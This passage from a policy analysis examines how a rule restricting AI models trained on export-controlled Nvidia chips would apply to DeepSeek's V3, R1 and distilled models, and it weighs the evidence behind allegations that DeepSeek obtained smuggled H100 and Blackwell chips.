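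Under the breach reading, the rule does not cover V3 if DeepSeek bought its 2,048 chips before the listing. Nvidia supports the view that DeepSeek acquired the chips legally. Its first public comment on DeepSeek described the computing power as "fully export control compliant", according to The Standard's *Nvidia says DeepSeek advances prove need for more of its chips*. It later said its own review pointed to "lawfully acquired H800 products, not H100", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI firm DeepSeek reportedly using shell companies*.

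Nvidia is not a neutral source, since an unlawful sale could get it into trouble too. But a government would have to prove the breach, and DeepSeek's technical report would not help, because it lists the chips used in training but not when or from whom the company bought them. Allegations that DeepSeek also had H100s would matter only if it had used them for V3.

The origin reading catches V3, as it would any model trained on Nvidia chips.

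### The objection that DeepSeek bought the chips lawfully

If DeepSeek did buy all its H800s in the summer of 2023, both the purchase and its later use of the chips complied with US rules. Under the type reading, other countries would still ban or restrict V3 because DeepSeek had used those chips, which looks like a penalty for doing something legal.

A supporter of the type reading could answer that the ozone treaty makes no exception for lawfully bought CFCs either, and that a lawfully bought H800 trains a model as well as a smuggled one. If governments are worried about what Chinese developers can build with advanced chips, the danger is the same however the developers got them.

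But the treaty also gave manufacturers time. The parties had five years just to assess a ban on products made with CFCs, and a factory could use that time to switch to water and keep its customers. DeepSeek had roughly a year between the listing of the H800 and the training of V3, and the best unlisted Nvidia chip it could buy then was the much weaker H20.

The H800 had been on the list for months when DeepSeek started training V3. If a made-with rule had been in force, the company would have known that a model trained on those chips might be shut out of foreign markets. The type reading would therefore not have punished DeepSeek retroactively for training V3, but it would have removed much of the value of chips the company had bought in good faith.

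A transition period would deal with this problem, but the rule would then cover fewer models. If it exempted models trained within two years of a chip's listing, DeepSeek could have used its H800s until October 2025, and the rule would not have covered V3.

Another option is to exempt chips that a developer can show it bought before BIS listed them, much as the ozone treaty's parties can exempt a non-party that submits data on its compliance. DeepSeek would have to produce invoices for its 2,048 chips, which an honest buyer should be able to do. This brings the type reading close to the breach reading, except that if the records are missing, the developer loses the case instead of the government.

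### What a rule would do to disclosure

Almost all the public evidence about V3's chips comes from DeepSeek. Epoch AI's calculation starts from the numbers in DeepSeek's technical report. Stanford CRFM relied on the same document, and the Nvidia employees whom Moolenaar quoted seem to have done so too. Nvidia's sales records would be an independent source, but they would show only which chips a customer received, not whether it used them to train V3.

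Publishing this information in 2024 probably helped DeepSeek. It suggested that the company had used only chips Nvidia was allowed to sell in China, and it made the engineering look more impressive. Under the type reading, disclosing the use of 2,048 H800s would be enough to get the model banned. DeepSeek could avoid this next time by describing its methods but not its hardware.

Under the origin reading, anyone outside the agreement who trained on Nvidia chips would have a reason not to mention them. Under the breach reading, a developer that bought its H800s lawfully would still want to name them, since that would help to clear it of suspicion. A developer with smuggled chips would keep quiet, as it presumably does already.

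A developer that did not disclose its training hardware would not be unusual. In *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of early May 2026. Their software searched each model's page, its code and any linked paper for signs of the training hardware, such as the name of a chip or of CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. They used a language model to classify the less clear cases. They found no usable sign for more than 40% of the models, and signs of Nvidia hardware for 1,581 of 3,876 models, or 41%.

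Even these numbers probably make a made-with rule look easier to apply than it would be. A reference to CUDA points to Nvidia but doesn't identify the chip. Under the type reading, a government has to know the chip, because in 2024 the H800 was on the list and the H20 was not. The reference may also mean only that the code can run on Nvidia hardware. But a sample based on downloads is likely to include many small models that no government would want to restrict.

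Larger companies have become more secretive as well. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclose, and the average fell from 58 points out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training compute was among the topics on which companies were least open. Some of the drop may be due to the index's new criteria and added companies, but some companies clearly disclosed less. The Israeli company AI21 Labs, for example, reported its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025. DeepSeek, which the index covered for the first time, got credit for disclosing the type and number of its chips and the length of the run, but not for total compute, which it had left others to calculate.

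Companies were already disclosing less without any made-with rule, so it would be hard to tell how much of any further decline a rule had caused. Still, it seems clear enough that a rule would reduce disclosure, at least under the type and origin readings.

A government could assume that any developer that did not name its chips had used controlled ones. Developers that had not used controlled chips would then have a strong reason to say so, which would make silence more informative. But if officials applied this rule to every model from outside the agreement, it would also cover many small models whose makers never thought to mention their hardware. Officials could exempt models below a certain amount of training compute, but to calculate a model's compute they need both the number of active parameters and the number of training tokens. They can get the parameter count from an openly released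 model, but usually not the token count, so the developer would have to disclose that too.

Developers could also lie. The check that would have ruled out H20s for V3 works only because DeepSeek published its chip count, hours and tokens together. A government could make disclosing all three a condition of import and punish false statements, but a foreign company that gives its weights away may have little property or income within the government's reach.

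Ríos and colleagues want developers to make hardware disclosure the norm, partly so that governments can see how much AI development depends on particular chips. DeepSeek's papers on V3 show how such disclosure can help. They explain in detail how the company worked around the H800's slower links, which is useful to an agency deciding which chip properties to restrict. If a made-with rule discouraged papers like these, BIS would find it harder to tell whether its chip controls were working.

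## DeepSeek-R1: a model built on another model

DeepSeek made R1 by further training V3-Base, the version of V3 before post-training, to reason through a problem before answering. This took about 5% as many GPU hours as training V3-Base. A made-with rule would therefore have to specify whether the chips used to train V3-Base count as used to make R1, and how much use of a controlled chip brings a model under the rule.

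### How DeepSeek made R1

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek trained it using only reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, software scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

For each question, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers. The software checked the final result of a math problem against the known solution, or ran a program against a set of tests. It also gave a reward for marking off the reasoning from the answer. The training method then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

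advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and score one point each, while the others score zero. The right answers then have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, within limits that keep each update small. DeepSeek made 10,400 updates with 32 questions each, so R1-Zero generated more than five million answers. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, a math competition for American high school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

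R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek made R1 itself in four steps:

1. It collected R1-Zero's answers to thousands of problems, kept the correct and readable ones, and had people and V3 rewrite them in a clearer style. It then fine-tuned V3-Base on these examples, meaning that it trained the model to imitate them.
2. It applied reinforcement learning much as it had for R1-Zero, with an added reward for staying in one language.
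3. It sampled several answers per problem from the resulting model and kept only correct ones, about 600,000 in all. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, some of them from V3's own training data, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran another 1,700 updates of reinforcement learning. The last 400 also rewarded helpful and harmless answers, as scored by separate models.

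In step 3, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base instead of continuing from the step 2 model, according to the supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025). R1's weights therefore come from V3-Base through steps 3 and 4 only. R1-Zero and the step 2 model influenced R1 only through the text they generated.

### The chips and the cost

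The January 2025 version of the paper did not give R1's training cost or the number of chips used (CTV News, *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*). DeepSeek published both figures in September, eight months after it released the model.

| Work | H800 hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Compared with V3-Base's hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | 3.6% |
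| Creating examples for fine-tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 | 0.2% |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | 1.5% |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 | 5.3% |

DeepSeek used 512 H800s, in 64 machines of eight. It ran them for about 198 hours to train R1-Zero and about 80 hours to train R1, and multiplying these times by 512 gives the GPU hours in the table. (The supplement also describes the 80 hours as "about 4 days", which is a little loose.)

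The $294,000 comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains. It also excludes the time DeepSeek spent on A100s first trying its methods on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, because DeepSeek left those hours out of the table. So DeepSeek used at least one type of chip that BIS had listed in 2022 to develop R1, though not to train its final weights. The A100s may well have come from High-Flyer's 2021 purchases.

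GPU hours measure how long chips run, not how much arithmetic they do. In reinforcement learning, chips spend much of their time generating answers one token at a time, and the speed of that step depends more on memory than on arithmetic. R1's added training probably used less than 5% as many FLOP as V3-Base's training.

### Which stages should count

If a made-with rule counted only the last stage of training, it would still cover R1 under the type reading, because DeepSeek used H800s throughout training. But a later developer could easily avoid the rule by training the base model on controlled chips and running the last stage on other chips.

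In 2024 the obvious chip for training R1 from V3-Base would have been the H20, which did not need a license. An H20 does arithmetic at about 15% of an H800's speed, so R1's 147,000 H800 hours would become roughly 980,000 H20 hours. On 2,048 H20s that is 20 days, perhaps less, since the H20's fast memory suits it to generating answers. Training V3-Base on the same H20s would take more than a year. A rule covering only the last stage of training would therefore leave the stage that needs the most computation unrestricted and delay the developer by a few weeks.

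Counting every earlier stage closes this gap. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model weights provides some precedent. According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a foreign model that the rule covered would have stayed covered after fine-tuning or other further training. The rule also added together the operations in pre-training and later training, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*.

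The drawback is that if V3-Base is a restricted model, so is every model anyone builds from its weights, however little V3-Base contributes to it and whatever chips they use. That includes models from developers who had nothing to do with DeepSeek's choice of hardware.

The rule would also have to specify whether a model inherits anything from text that another model wrote. This matters a great deal for R1, because R1-Zero took 101,000 of the 147,000 hours and all of that work reached R1 as text. If text does not count, a developer could run its reinforcement learning on smuggled chips, save the best answers, and use lawful chips to fine-tune the final model on them.

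But if training on a model's text does count as building on that model, then V3 and R1 are each partly built on the other. DeepSeek used V3 to help rewrite the examples for R1 and, according to the V3 report, used an internal R1 model to write reasoning examples for V3's post-training. DeepSeek also acknowledges that some of the web pages in V3-Base's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, though it says it did not intentionally include such material in the final phase of pre-training. On a strict view, V3 and almost any other model trained on recent web pages would therefore be built on OpenAI's models too.

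A more workable version would count only text that a developer generated on purpose to train the model, which would include R1-Zero's answers but not stray web pages. However, a government would then have to prove where the training data came from and what the developer intended, as well as which chips the developer used.

### Setting a minimum share

A rule that counts every stage needs a lower limit, or an afternoon of training on one H100 would be enough to restrict a model. Regulators have used shares of training compute for related purposes. Under the European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model may become responsible for it as the provider. The indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original training compute, according to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers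 of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The AI Diffusion Rule let certain approved data centers fine-tune a controlled model if this took no more than 25% of the original training operations.

The table applies minimum shares of 10% and 25% to R1. The share is the GPU hours on controlled chips divided by the total of about 2.93 million GPU hours for V3-Base and R1. The R1 hours include R1-Zero and the creation of examples, to give the rule its widest reach.

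| Case | Share on controlled chips | 10% minimum | 25% minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on controlled chips, as DeepSeek did under the type reading | 100% | Covered | Covered |
| V3-Base on controlled chips, the rest on others | 95% | Covered | Covered |
| V3-Base on other chips, the rest on controlled chips | 5% | Not covered | Not covered |

The last case is the most awkward, and it is realistic under the breach reading. If DeepSeek had trained V3-Base on lawfully bought H800s and done all the R1-specific work on smuggled chips, neither minimum would have covered R1. DeepSeek could have doubled the added training and still fallen just short of 10%, and it would have needed more than six times the actual amount to reach 25%.

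This is a serious weakness, because the added training made R1 a reasoning model. R1-Zero's gain on the AIME took less than 4% as many GPU hours as training V3-Base. A training stage's share of compute can be very different from its contribution to the model's abilities.

A minimum of 3% would cover the case in the table if the rule measured hours, but R1's share might fall below 3% if it measured FLOP. With a minimum that low, a government would also need accurate figures for every stage, which developers rarely publish. When a company cannot find out or estimate the original model's compute, the EU guidelines use a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models with "systemic risk" and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. A made-with rule could also use a fixed amount, in its case of controlled compute. A government would then not need to know the total, but it would still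 have to prove how much of the training took place on controlled chips.

### The distilled versions

DeepSeek also released six smaller models with R1. It made them by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Four are built on versions of Qwen2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and two on versions of Meta's Llama. DeepSeek fine-tuned each on the 800,000 examples from step 3, most of which came from an intermediate version of R1 rather than the final one.

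The amount of training was tiny. The examples average 5,355 tokens, which makes about 4.3 billion tokens in total, and DeepSeek went through them two or three times. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, a figure that DeepSeek gives in its V3 report. For the version based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

- original training: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (18 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP
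- DeepSeek's fine-tuning: 6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (12.9 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP.

DeepSeek thus added about 0.07% to the compute used to train the base model. At 40% of peak speed, 512 H800s could do that much computation in under four hours. Even with the 5,000 GPU hours used to create the examples, the total added is below 0.3%.

If the rule also counts the teacher's training, DeepSeek's share of the compute behind the distilled model rises from less than 0.1% to about 50%, because V3-Base and R1 together took roughly as much compute as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The distilled model would then be covered under either a 10% or a 25% minimum if the H800s were controlled inputs. The choice between those minimums doesn't change the result under either way of counting.

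To apply a rule that counts everything, a government would have to trace four sets of chips:

- those that Alibaba or Meta used to train the original model
- those that DeepSeek used to train the teacher
- those that ran the teacher while it wrote the examples
- those that DeepSeek used for the final fine-tuning.

DeepSeek's cost table covers the teacher model and the examples but has no entry for fine-tuning the six distilled models. A government would need evidence about the original models from other companies, one of them Chinese.

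If the rule instead follows only the weights and has a 10% minimum, DeepSeek's fine-tuning is too small to count, so the outcome for a distilled model depends on its original developer.

| Model | Type reading | Breach reading | Origin reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Covered | Not covered if DeepSeek bought its H800s before October 2023 | Covered |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Covered, since Meta used H100s | Not covered, since Meta could buy H100s freely | Covered |
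| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Depends on which chips Alibaba used | Depends on how Alibaba obtained them | Covered if Alibaba used Nvidia chips |

The type reading gives an absurd result for Llama. Meta's own model could circulate freely because it comes from the United States, which would presumably belong to the agreement, but DeepSeek's version would be banned or restricted because Meta had trained the original on H100s. A rule could avoid this by counting only chips used by developers outside the agreement, but it would then not cover DeepSeek's Llama version.

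The EU guidelines suggest another solution. Under them, later training by the original developer never creates a new model, and the one-third test applies only to other companies, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). If a made-with rule borrowed this approach, R1 would have the same status as V3, since DeepSeek developed both. The distilled versions would remain Alibaba's and Meta's models, because DeepSeek's changes are far below the one-third threshold. The guidelines cover who is responsible for a model in the EU, so they are only an analogy, but this outcome is easier to defend than the one in the table.

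Following the weights is probably the best option. It covers R1 whenever it covers V3, without requiring a government to trace every piece of text in the training data. But it leaves distillation as a way around the rule, and distillation can transfer substantial ability. DeepSeek tested the method on its older model V2.5, using data from expert models built with R1's help, and V2.5's score on a set of math problems rose from 74.6% to 83.2%. A company could train a powerful teacher model on smuggled chips, never release it, and publish only student models whose weights the rule would not cover.

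## The allegations that DeepSeek obtained banned chips

Under the breach reading, a made-with rule does not cover V3 or R1 if DeepSeek bought its H800s before October 2023. But since January 2025, analysts, journalists and US officials have alleged that DeepSeek also had chips Nvidia could not legally sell to it.

The allegations involve three separate claims: that DeepSeek possessed banned chips, that it used them to train a particular model, and that the chips reached it in breach of export law. Proving one does not prove the others. A company can use a smuggled H100 to answer customers' questions without training a model on it. Before November 2026, it could also train a model on Blackwell chips it rented abroad, which was often legal.

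### Estimates of DeepSeek's stock

When R1 came out, many people in the industry doubted that DeepSeek had used so few chips. The chief executive of another AI company said that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, according to Wccftech's *Chinese AI Lab DeepSeek Has 50,000 NVIDIA H100 AI GPUs*.

On January 31, 2025, the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published a much lower estimate of DeepSeek's H100s in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The firm believed DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 Hopper chips of all types, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. The remaining 30,000 or so were presumably H20s. The total does not include High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s.

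Patel and colleagues attributed the size of DeepSeek's cluster to the lag in export controls. That explanation fits the A100s, H800s and H20s, which Nvidia could sell in China for a time. It fits the H100s less well, because Nvidia had only just begun to ship them when BIS restricted them.

They also suspected that DeepSeek had left R1's training compute out of its paper because publishing the figure would have revealed a larger stock of chips. DeepSeek later published a small figure, 147,000 H800 hours. If it is accurate, the suspicion was wrong, but DeepSeek is the only source for it.

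The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek's Background Raises Multiple Concerns*, citing a WIRED article of January 25, says that DeepSeek denied having used export-controlled chips that might have entered China illegally. At least in this paraphrase, the denial does not address whether DeepSeek owned such chips.

The Diplomat's *Is China's DeepSeek Using Smuggled AI Chips From Singapore?* (2025) reports that by the end of January the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips, and that White House and FBI officials were asking whether it had done so through third parties in Singapore.

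### The House committee's report of April 2025

The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party released an investigative report on DeepSeek on April 16, 2025. The committee said in its announcement, *Krishnamoorthi, Moolenaar Release Report on Chinese AI Firm DeepSeek* (2025), that DeepSeek had over 60,000 Nvidia chips and may have obtained them by circumventing the export controls.

The committee took this figure from SemiAnalysis, so it is not an independent estimate. It consists of 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. All four chips needed a license for export to China by the day of the report, but DeepSeek and High-Flyer could have bought most of them before that requirement applied. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, are hard to explain as lawful purchases.

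The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later used firmer wording. Nine days after the report, the committee wrote in its weekly newsletter, *The Select* (2025), that Nvidia chips "were illicitly diverted" to DeepSeek. In the January 2026 letter about Nvidia's technical help, its chairman stated as fact that DeepSeek "runs on advanced NVIDIA chips restricted from export to China", citing only the 2025 report. Even if true, this claim would not show which chips trained R1 or how DeepSeek got its chips.

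### H100s and shell companies, June 2025

In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had access to "large volumes" of H100s and had "sought to use" shell companies in Southeast Asia to evade export controls. The official spoke anonymously and declined to say whether the attempt had succeeded or to give details about the shell companies. NDTV published the story as *DeepSeek Aids China's Military And Evaded Export Controls*.

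The official also said that DeepSeek was trying to get remote access to US chips in Southeast Asian data centers. Such remote access was still legal in most cases, as NDTV notes, so DeepSeek could have had "access" to H100s without smuggling any.

Three other people told Reuters that DeepSeek had H100s that it had obtained after the ban, though far fewer than 50,000. Reuters could not verify how many. If these people were right, someone had probably broken US law to supply the chips. But the three people did not connect the H100s to any model.

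DeepSeek did not answer questions about its chips. When Reuters asked Nvidia about H100s, Nvidia replied that DeepSeek had used lawful H800s. This does not contradict the three sources, because they described which chips DeepSeek had, not which ones it used. DeepSeek could have trained V3 and R1 on legal H800s while also having a few thousand illegal H100s.

### Blackwell chips, December 2025 and February 2026

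On December 10, 2025, the technology publication The Information reported that DeepSeek was using several thousand smuggled Blackwell chips to train its next major model. It cited six people familiar with the matter, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Suppliers first lawfully delivered servers containing the chips to data centers in countries where Nvidia could sell them. After the servers passed inspection, dealers allegedly moved them to China.

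Bloomberg Law's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) does not name the countries, while The Decoder places the data centers in Southeast Asia. No one named a dealer or a data center that an outsider could check.

Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which "seems far-fetched", and DeepSeek did not respond, according to China Money Network. *Nvidia Denies 'Far-Fetched' Claims as Chip-Smuggling Allegations Target China's DeepSeek* (Alleyne, 2025) reported that Nvidia also promised to investigate any credible tip. Nvidia's reply is weaker than a denial, because it might well have seen nothing unusual if dealers moved the servers after Nvidia or its partners had installed and tested them.

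A senior Trump administration official made a similar claim in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026). The official said the chips were probably in a cluster at DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China, and expected the company to remove technical signs that it had used American chips.

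The official did not name the model but expected its release within about a week. DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out two months later, so the official almost certainly meant V4.

Legally, the location is the most important detail. A Blackwell chip in Malaysia might have been rented lawfully, but bringing one into Inner Mongolia required a US license, and US policy was to refuse such licenses. Unlike the A100, Blackwell chips were never freely sold in China before the controls. In an earlier version of the story in the Deccan Herald, the official emphasized that DeepSeek's possession of the chips could itself be an export violation.

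Still, the official said only that the chips were "likely" there, and would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained them. Nvidia declined to comment and DeepSeek did not respond. It is unclear whether the government had its own evidence or relied partly on The Information's sources, in which case the two accounts would be less independent than they look.

### Investigations and prosecutions

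No court record appears to name DeepSeek as the recipient of smuggled chips. The most often mentioned case began in Singapore on February 26, 2025, when the authorities arrested three men in raids. Prosecutors accused them of lying to suppliers about who would end up with certain goods. Two allegedly did so in 2024 and the third in 2023, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore charges 3 with fraud linked to movement of Nvidia chips* (2025).

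Local media linked the case to DeepSeek, but The Sun Malaysia reported that the charge sheets "did not mention Nvidia chips, DeepSeek or China". Singapore's law minister, K Shanmugam, said the case was unrelated to speculation about evasion of US export controls (Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025)). But he confirmed that the goods were Dell and Super Micro servers that could contain restricted Nvidia chips. The servers had gone on to Malaysia, and investigators were still trying to find out where they went next, according to The Star's *Singapore adds charges against men suspected of server fraud* (2025).

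Six weeks later, the House committee's report nevertheless said the three men had been charged over illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Singapore's government passed on a statement from Nvidia that there was no reason to believe DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore (Asia Times).

By July 2026, prosecutors had charged a fourth person in the case and were bringing charges against four companies. None of the four individuals had entered a plea by then (*Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026)). In November, prosecutors brought 41 charges against a fifth person, a company director, over 917 servers (AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026)). If each server held eight Nvidia chips, as is common, there would be about 7,300 chips, more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3. But Chua (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, still wrote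 in July that the servers "possibly" contained such chips.

US prosecutors have brought several larger cases. In March 2026 they charged three people at Super Micro with diverting servers worth at least $2.5 billion to China, and accused them of deceiving an American inspector (Choudhury, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*, 2026). In October they arrested a California business owner for allegedly smuggling another $300 million worth (US Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). Faisal (*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026) counts eleven defendants, two of whom have pleaded guilty, in four cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026.

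These cases make it much more plausible that a Chinese company could obtain thousands of banned chips, so "far-fetched" is no longer an accurate general description of smuggling. The cases do not show that DeepSeek was one of the buyers. Prosecutors have to prove that a defendant illegally sent chips toward China, and they can often do this without establishing who ended up using them.

US officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting chips, but the reports cited here do not establish that DeepSeek received any from it. The Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to it in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026). The Commerce Department put the company on a trade blacklist on November 23, 2026, and Singapore is continuing its own investigation (AsiaOne's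 *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026)). Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

### Which evidence supports which fact

The table separates the three facts for each claim.

| Claim | DeepSeek possessed banned chips | It trained a named model on them | They arrived in breach of law |
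|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis estimate, January 2025 | About 10,000 H100s | Not specified | Not specified |
| House committee report, April 2025 | Same estimate | No particular run identified | Suspected |
| State Department official, June 2025 | "Access" to many H100s | Not specified | Attempt alleged, success not confirmed |
| Three people who spoke to Reuters, June 2025 | H100s, far fewer than 50,000 | Not specified | Implied, since DeepSeek got them after the ban |
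| The Information's six sources, December 2025 | Thousands of Blackwells | Yes, an upcoming model | Yes |
| Administration official, February 2026 | Blackwells, probably in Inner Mongolia | Yes, almost certainly V4 | Possible; route not disclosed |
| Singapore and US prosecutions | No link to DeepSeek shown | No | Alleged or admitted, but for other parties |

The claims about H100s do not change the result for V3 or R1, because nobody has offered public evidence that DeepSeek trained either model on an H100. The claims concern whether DeepSeek had the chips and, to some extent, whether anyone breached export controls. For V4, witnesses and an official have alleged that DeepSeek had banned chips, that export controls were breached, and that DeepSeek trained the model on those chips.

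V3 could fall under the breach reading even if no chips were smuggled. US rules also restrict the use of chips in Chinese supercomputers above a certain size, and the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* argues that the cluster DeepSeek used for V3 probably broke this restriction. If so, an otherwise ordinary sale of H800s in summer 2023 may have been unlawful because of where the chips were going. However, the breach reading applies only if a chip *reached* the developer unlawfully. If the seller did not know about the cluster, or DeepSeek decided to build it only later, the breach may lie in how the chips were used, and the breach reading would not apply.

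### The mixed-stock problem

Suppose a developer has 2,000 legal chips and 4,000 smuggled ones. Over 50 days, it needs 2.4 million GPU hours for a model's final training run and 4.8 million for experiments and serving its existing customers. It runs the final training on the legal chips and everything else on the smuggled ones. The developer can then truthfully report that it trained the model on 2,000 legal chips.

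Without the smuggled chips, the same work would have taken 150 days, or the developer would have had to give up most of its experiments. The chips made a large difference to when the model appeared and how good it was, even though they were not used in the final training run.

DeepSeek could easily have trained V3 on H800s while also holding banned chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that it had about five times as many H800s as it needed for V3, and it shared its chips with High-Flyer for trading, research, training and serving. Patel and colleagues add that the chips were in several places. DeepSeek's published account of V3 would be equally accurate whether the company had no H100s or 10,000.

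A made-with rule could try to deal with this by counting experiments as well as the final run. In the example, the smuggled share would then rise from zero to two-thirds. But a government would need a record of which jobs ran on which machines, and only the developer has one.

Another approach is to stop asking which chip did what and assume that the developer spread all its work evenly over its stock. Applied to SemiAnalysis's estimate, this gives the H100s a share of 20%, because they are 10,000 of 50,000 Hopper chips. That is above a 10% minimum and below a 25% one. It is a crude measure, though, since an H20 does arithmetic at only about 15% of the speed of an H100 or H800. Counted by speed, 30,000 H20s are worth about 4,500 H100s, and the share becomes

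10,000 ÷ (10,000 + 10,000 + 4,500) ≈ 41%,

which is above both minimums. If DeepSeek had 1,000 H100s instead, the share would be about 6%, below both. Since Reuters's sources said only that the number was far below 50,000, either could be right. The ban on a model would depend on an estimate that nobody outside the company can check.

The assumption would also be unfair to a developer that kept its illegal chips away from a model, although sympathy for such a developer is probably limited. A stricter government could treat every model as covered if the developer possessed any smuggled chips while making it. The government would not have to prove that the developer used them. But the rule would penalize the company for smuggling, much as a blacklist does, and would no longer depend on how it made the model.

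### Intelligence, records and witnesses

A government that bans a model has to justify the decision to the companies that use it and, in an international agreement, to the other members. Some kinds of evidence available on DeepSeek would support such a justification much better than others.

Intelligence may be the best source on whether there are Blackwell chips in Inner Mongolia, since no inspector can go there to check. But the official who made the claim would not say what it was based on, though governments usually have good reasons to protect their sources. DeepSeek cannot rebut evidence it has not seen. A country that relies on free Chinese models would have to trust Washington at a time when American officials are arguing about chip sales to China and American companies compete with DeepSeek. A government could show the evidence confidentially to its partners or to a judge, which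 would help persuade allies but would do little to persuade the public.

Invoices, shipping documents and company registers are easier to share and check, but anyone diverting chips has a reason to falsify them. The Singapore charges concern allegedly false statements about who would use the servers. An investigator can show that such a statement is false by finding that the servers are no longer where they should be, though this does not reveal who has them now.

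Research by C4ADS (2026), an organization that investigates illicit networks, gives some idea of how much public records can reveal. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, for $1.7 million. It also found 50 shipments in trade data for 2023 to 2025, worth about $13.4 million, that reached Hong Kong and mainland China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At the roughly $30,000 a chip that the universities paid, those shipments would amount to fewer than 500 chips.

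C4ADS says that its totals almost certainly understate the trade. Those totals are far smaller than the thousands of Blackwells that DeepSeek allegedly obtained, and C4ADS's executive summary does not mention DeepSeek. Universities have to publish many of their purchases, while a private company like DeepSeek can buy chips without announcing it.

Records can more easily support a developer's case. Invoices from the summer of 2023 could show that DeepSeek lawfully bought enough H800s to train V3, but they could not show that it had no other chips.

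Nvidia is developing a feature to track the location of its newer Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder. This could help prove that a chip was in China, but an investigator would still have to find out what it was computing.

An engineer who worked on the cluster could testify to all three facts: which chips were there, what ran on them, and where they came from. Witnesses are therefore the most valuable source for a made-with rule. Testifying would be dangerous, though, because they would be helping a foreign government against a prominent Chinese company. The Information's six sources stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of them saw the chips and how many heard about them from a colleague. The House committee recommended protecting people who report export violations and paying them part of the resulting penalties. This might produce more witnesses, but a lawyer for DeepSeek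 would use the payment to question their credibility.

DeepSeek's silence on the allegations is weak evidence either way. Companies often ignore reporters' questions, and DeepSeek has also ignored questions about its privacy practices. Its silence would be stronger evidence if a government had formally requested records and given the company a fair chance to produce them.

The allegations do not have to meet the standard of a criminal trial. The Commerce Department, for example, blacklisted Megaspeed while prosecutors were still investigating it. But a blacklisting requires only a case against a company, while a made-with rule requires evidence connecting the chips to a model. For V4, the testimony making that connection comes from one unnamed official and six unnamed sources. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* now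 adds some physical evidence. It finds traces of Blackwell in V4's published weights, though these cannot show where the chips were or whether anyone broke the law to get them.

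## DeepSeek-V4: what the published weights show about the chips

For V3 and R1, the public evidence about which chips DeepSeek used comes mainly from DeepSeek. Outsiders had little chance of identifying the chips from a finished model. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) described this as a gap in US capability and an obstacle to enforcing export controls.

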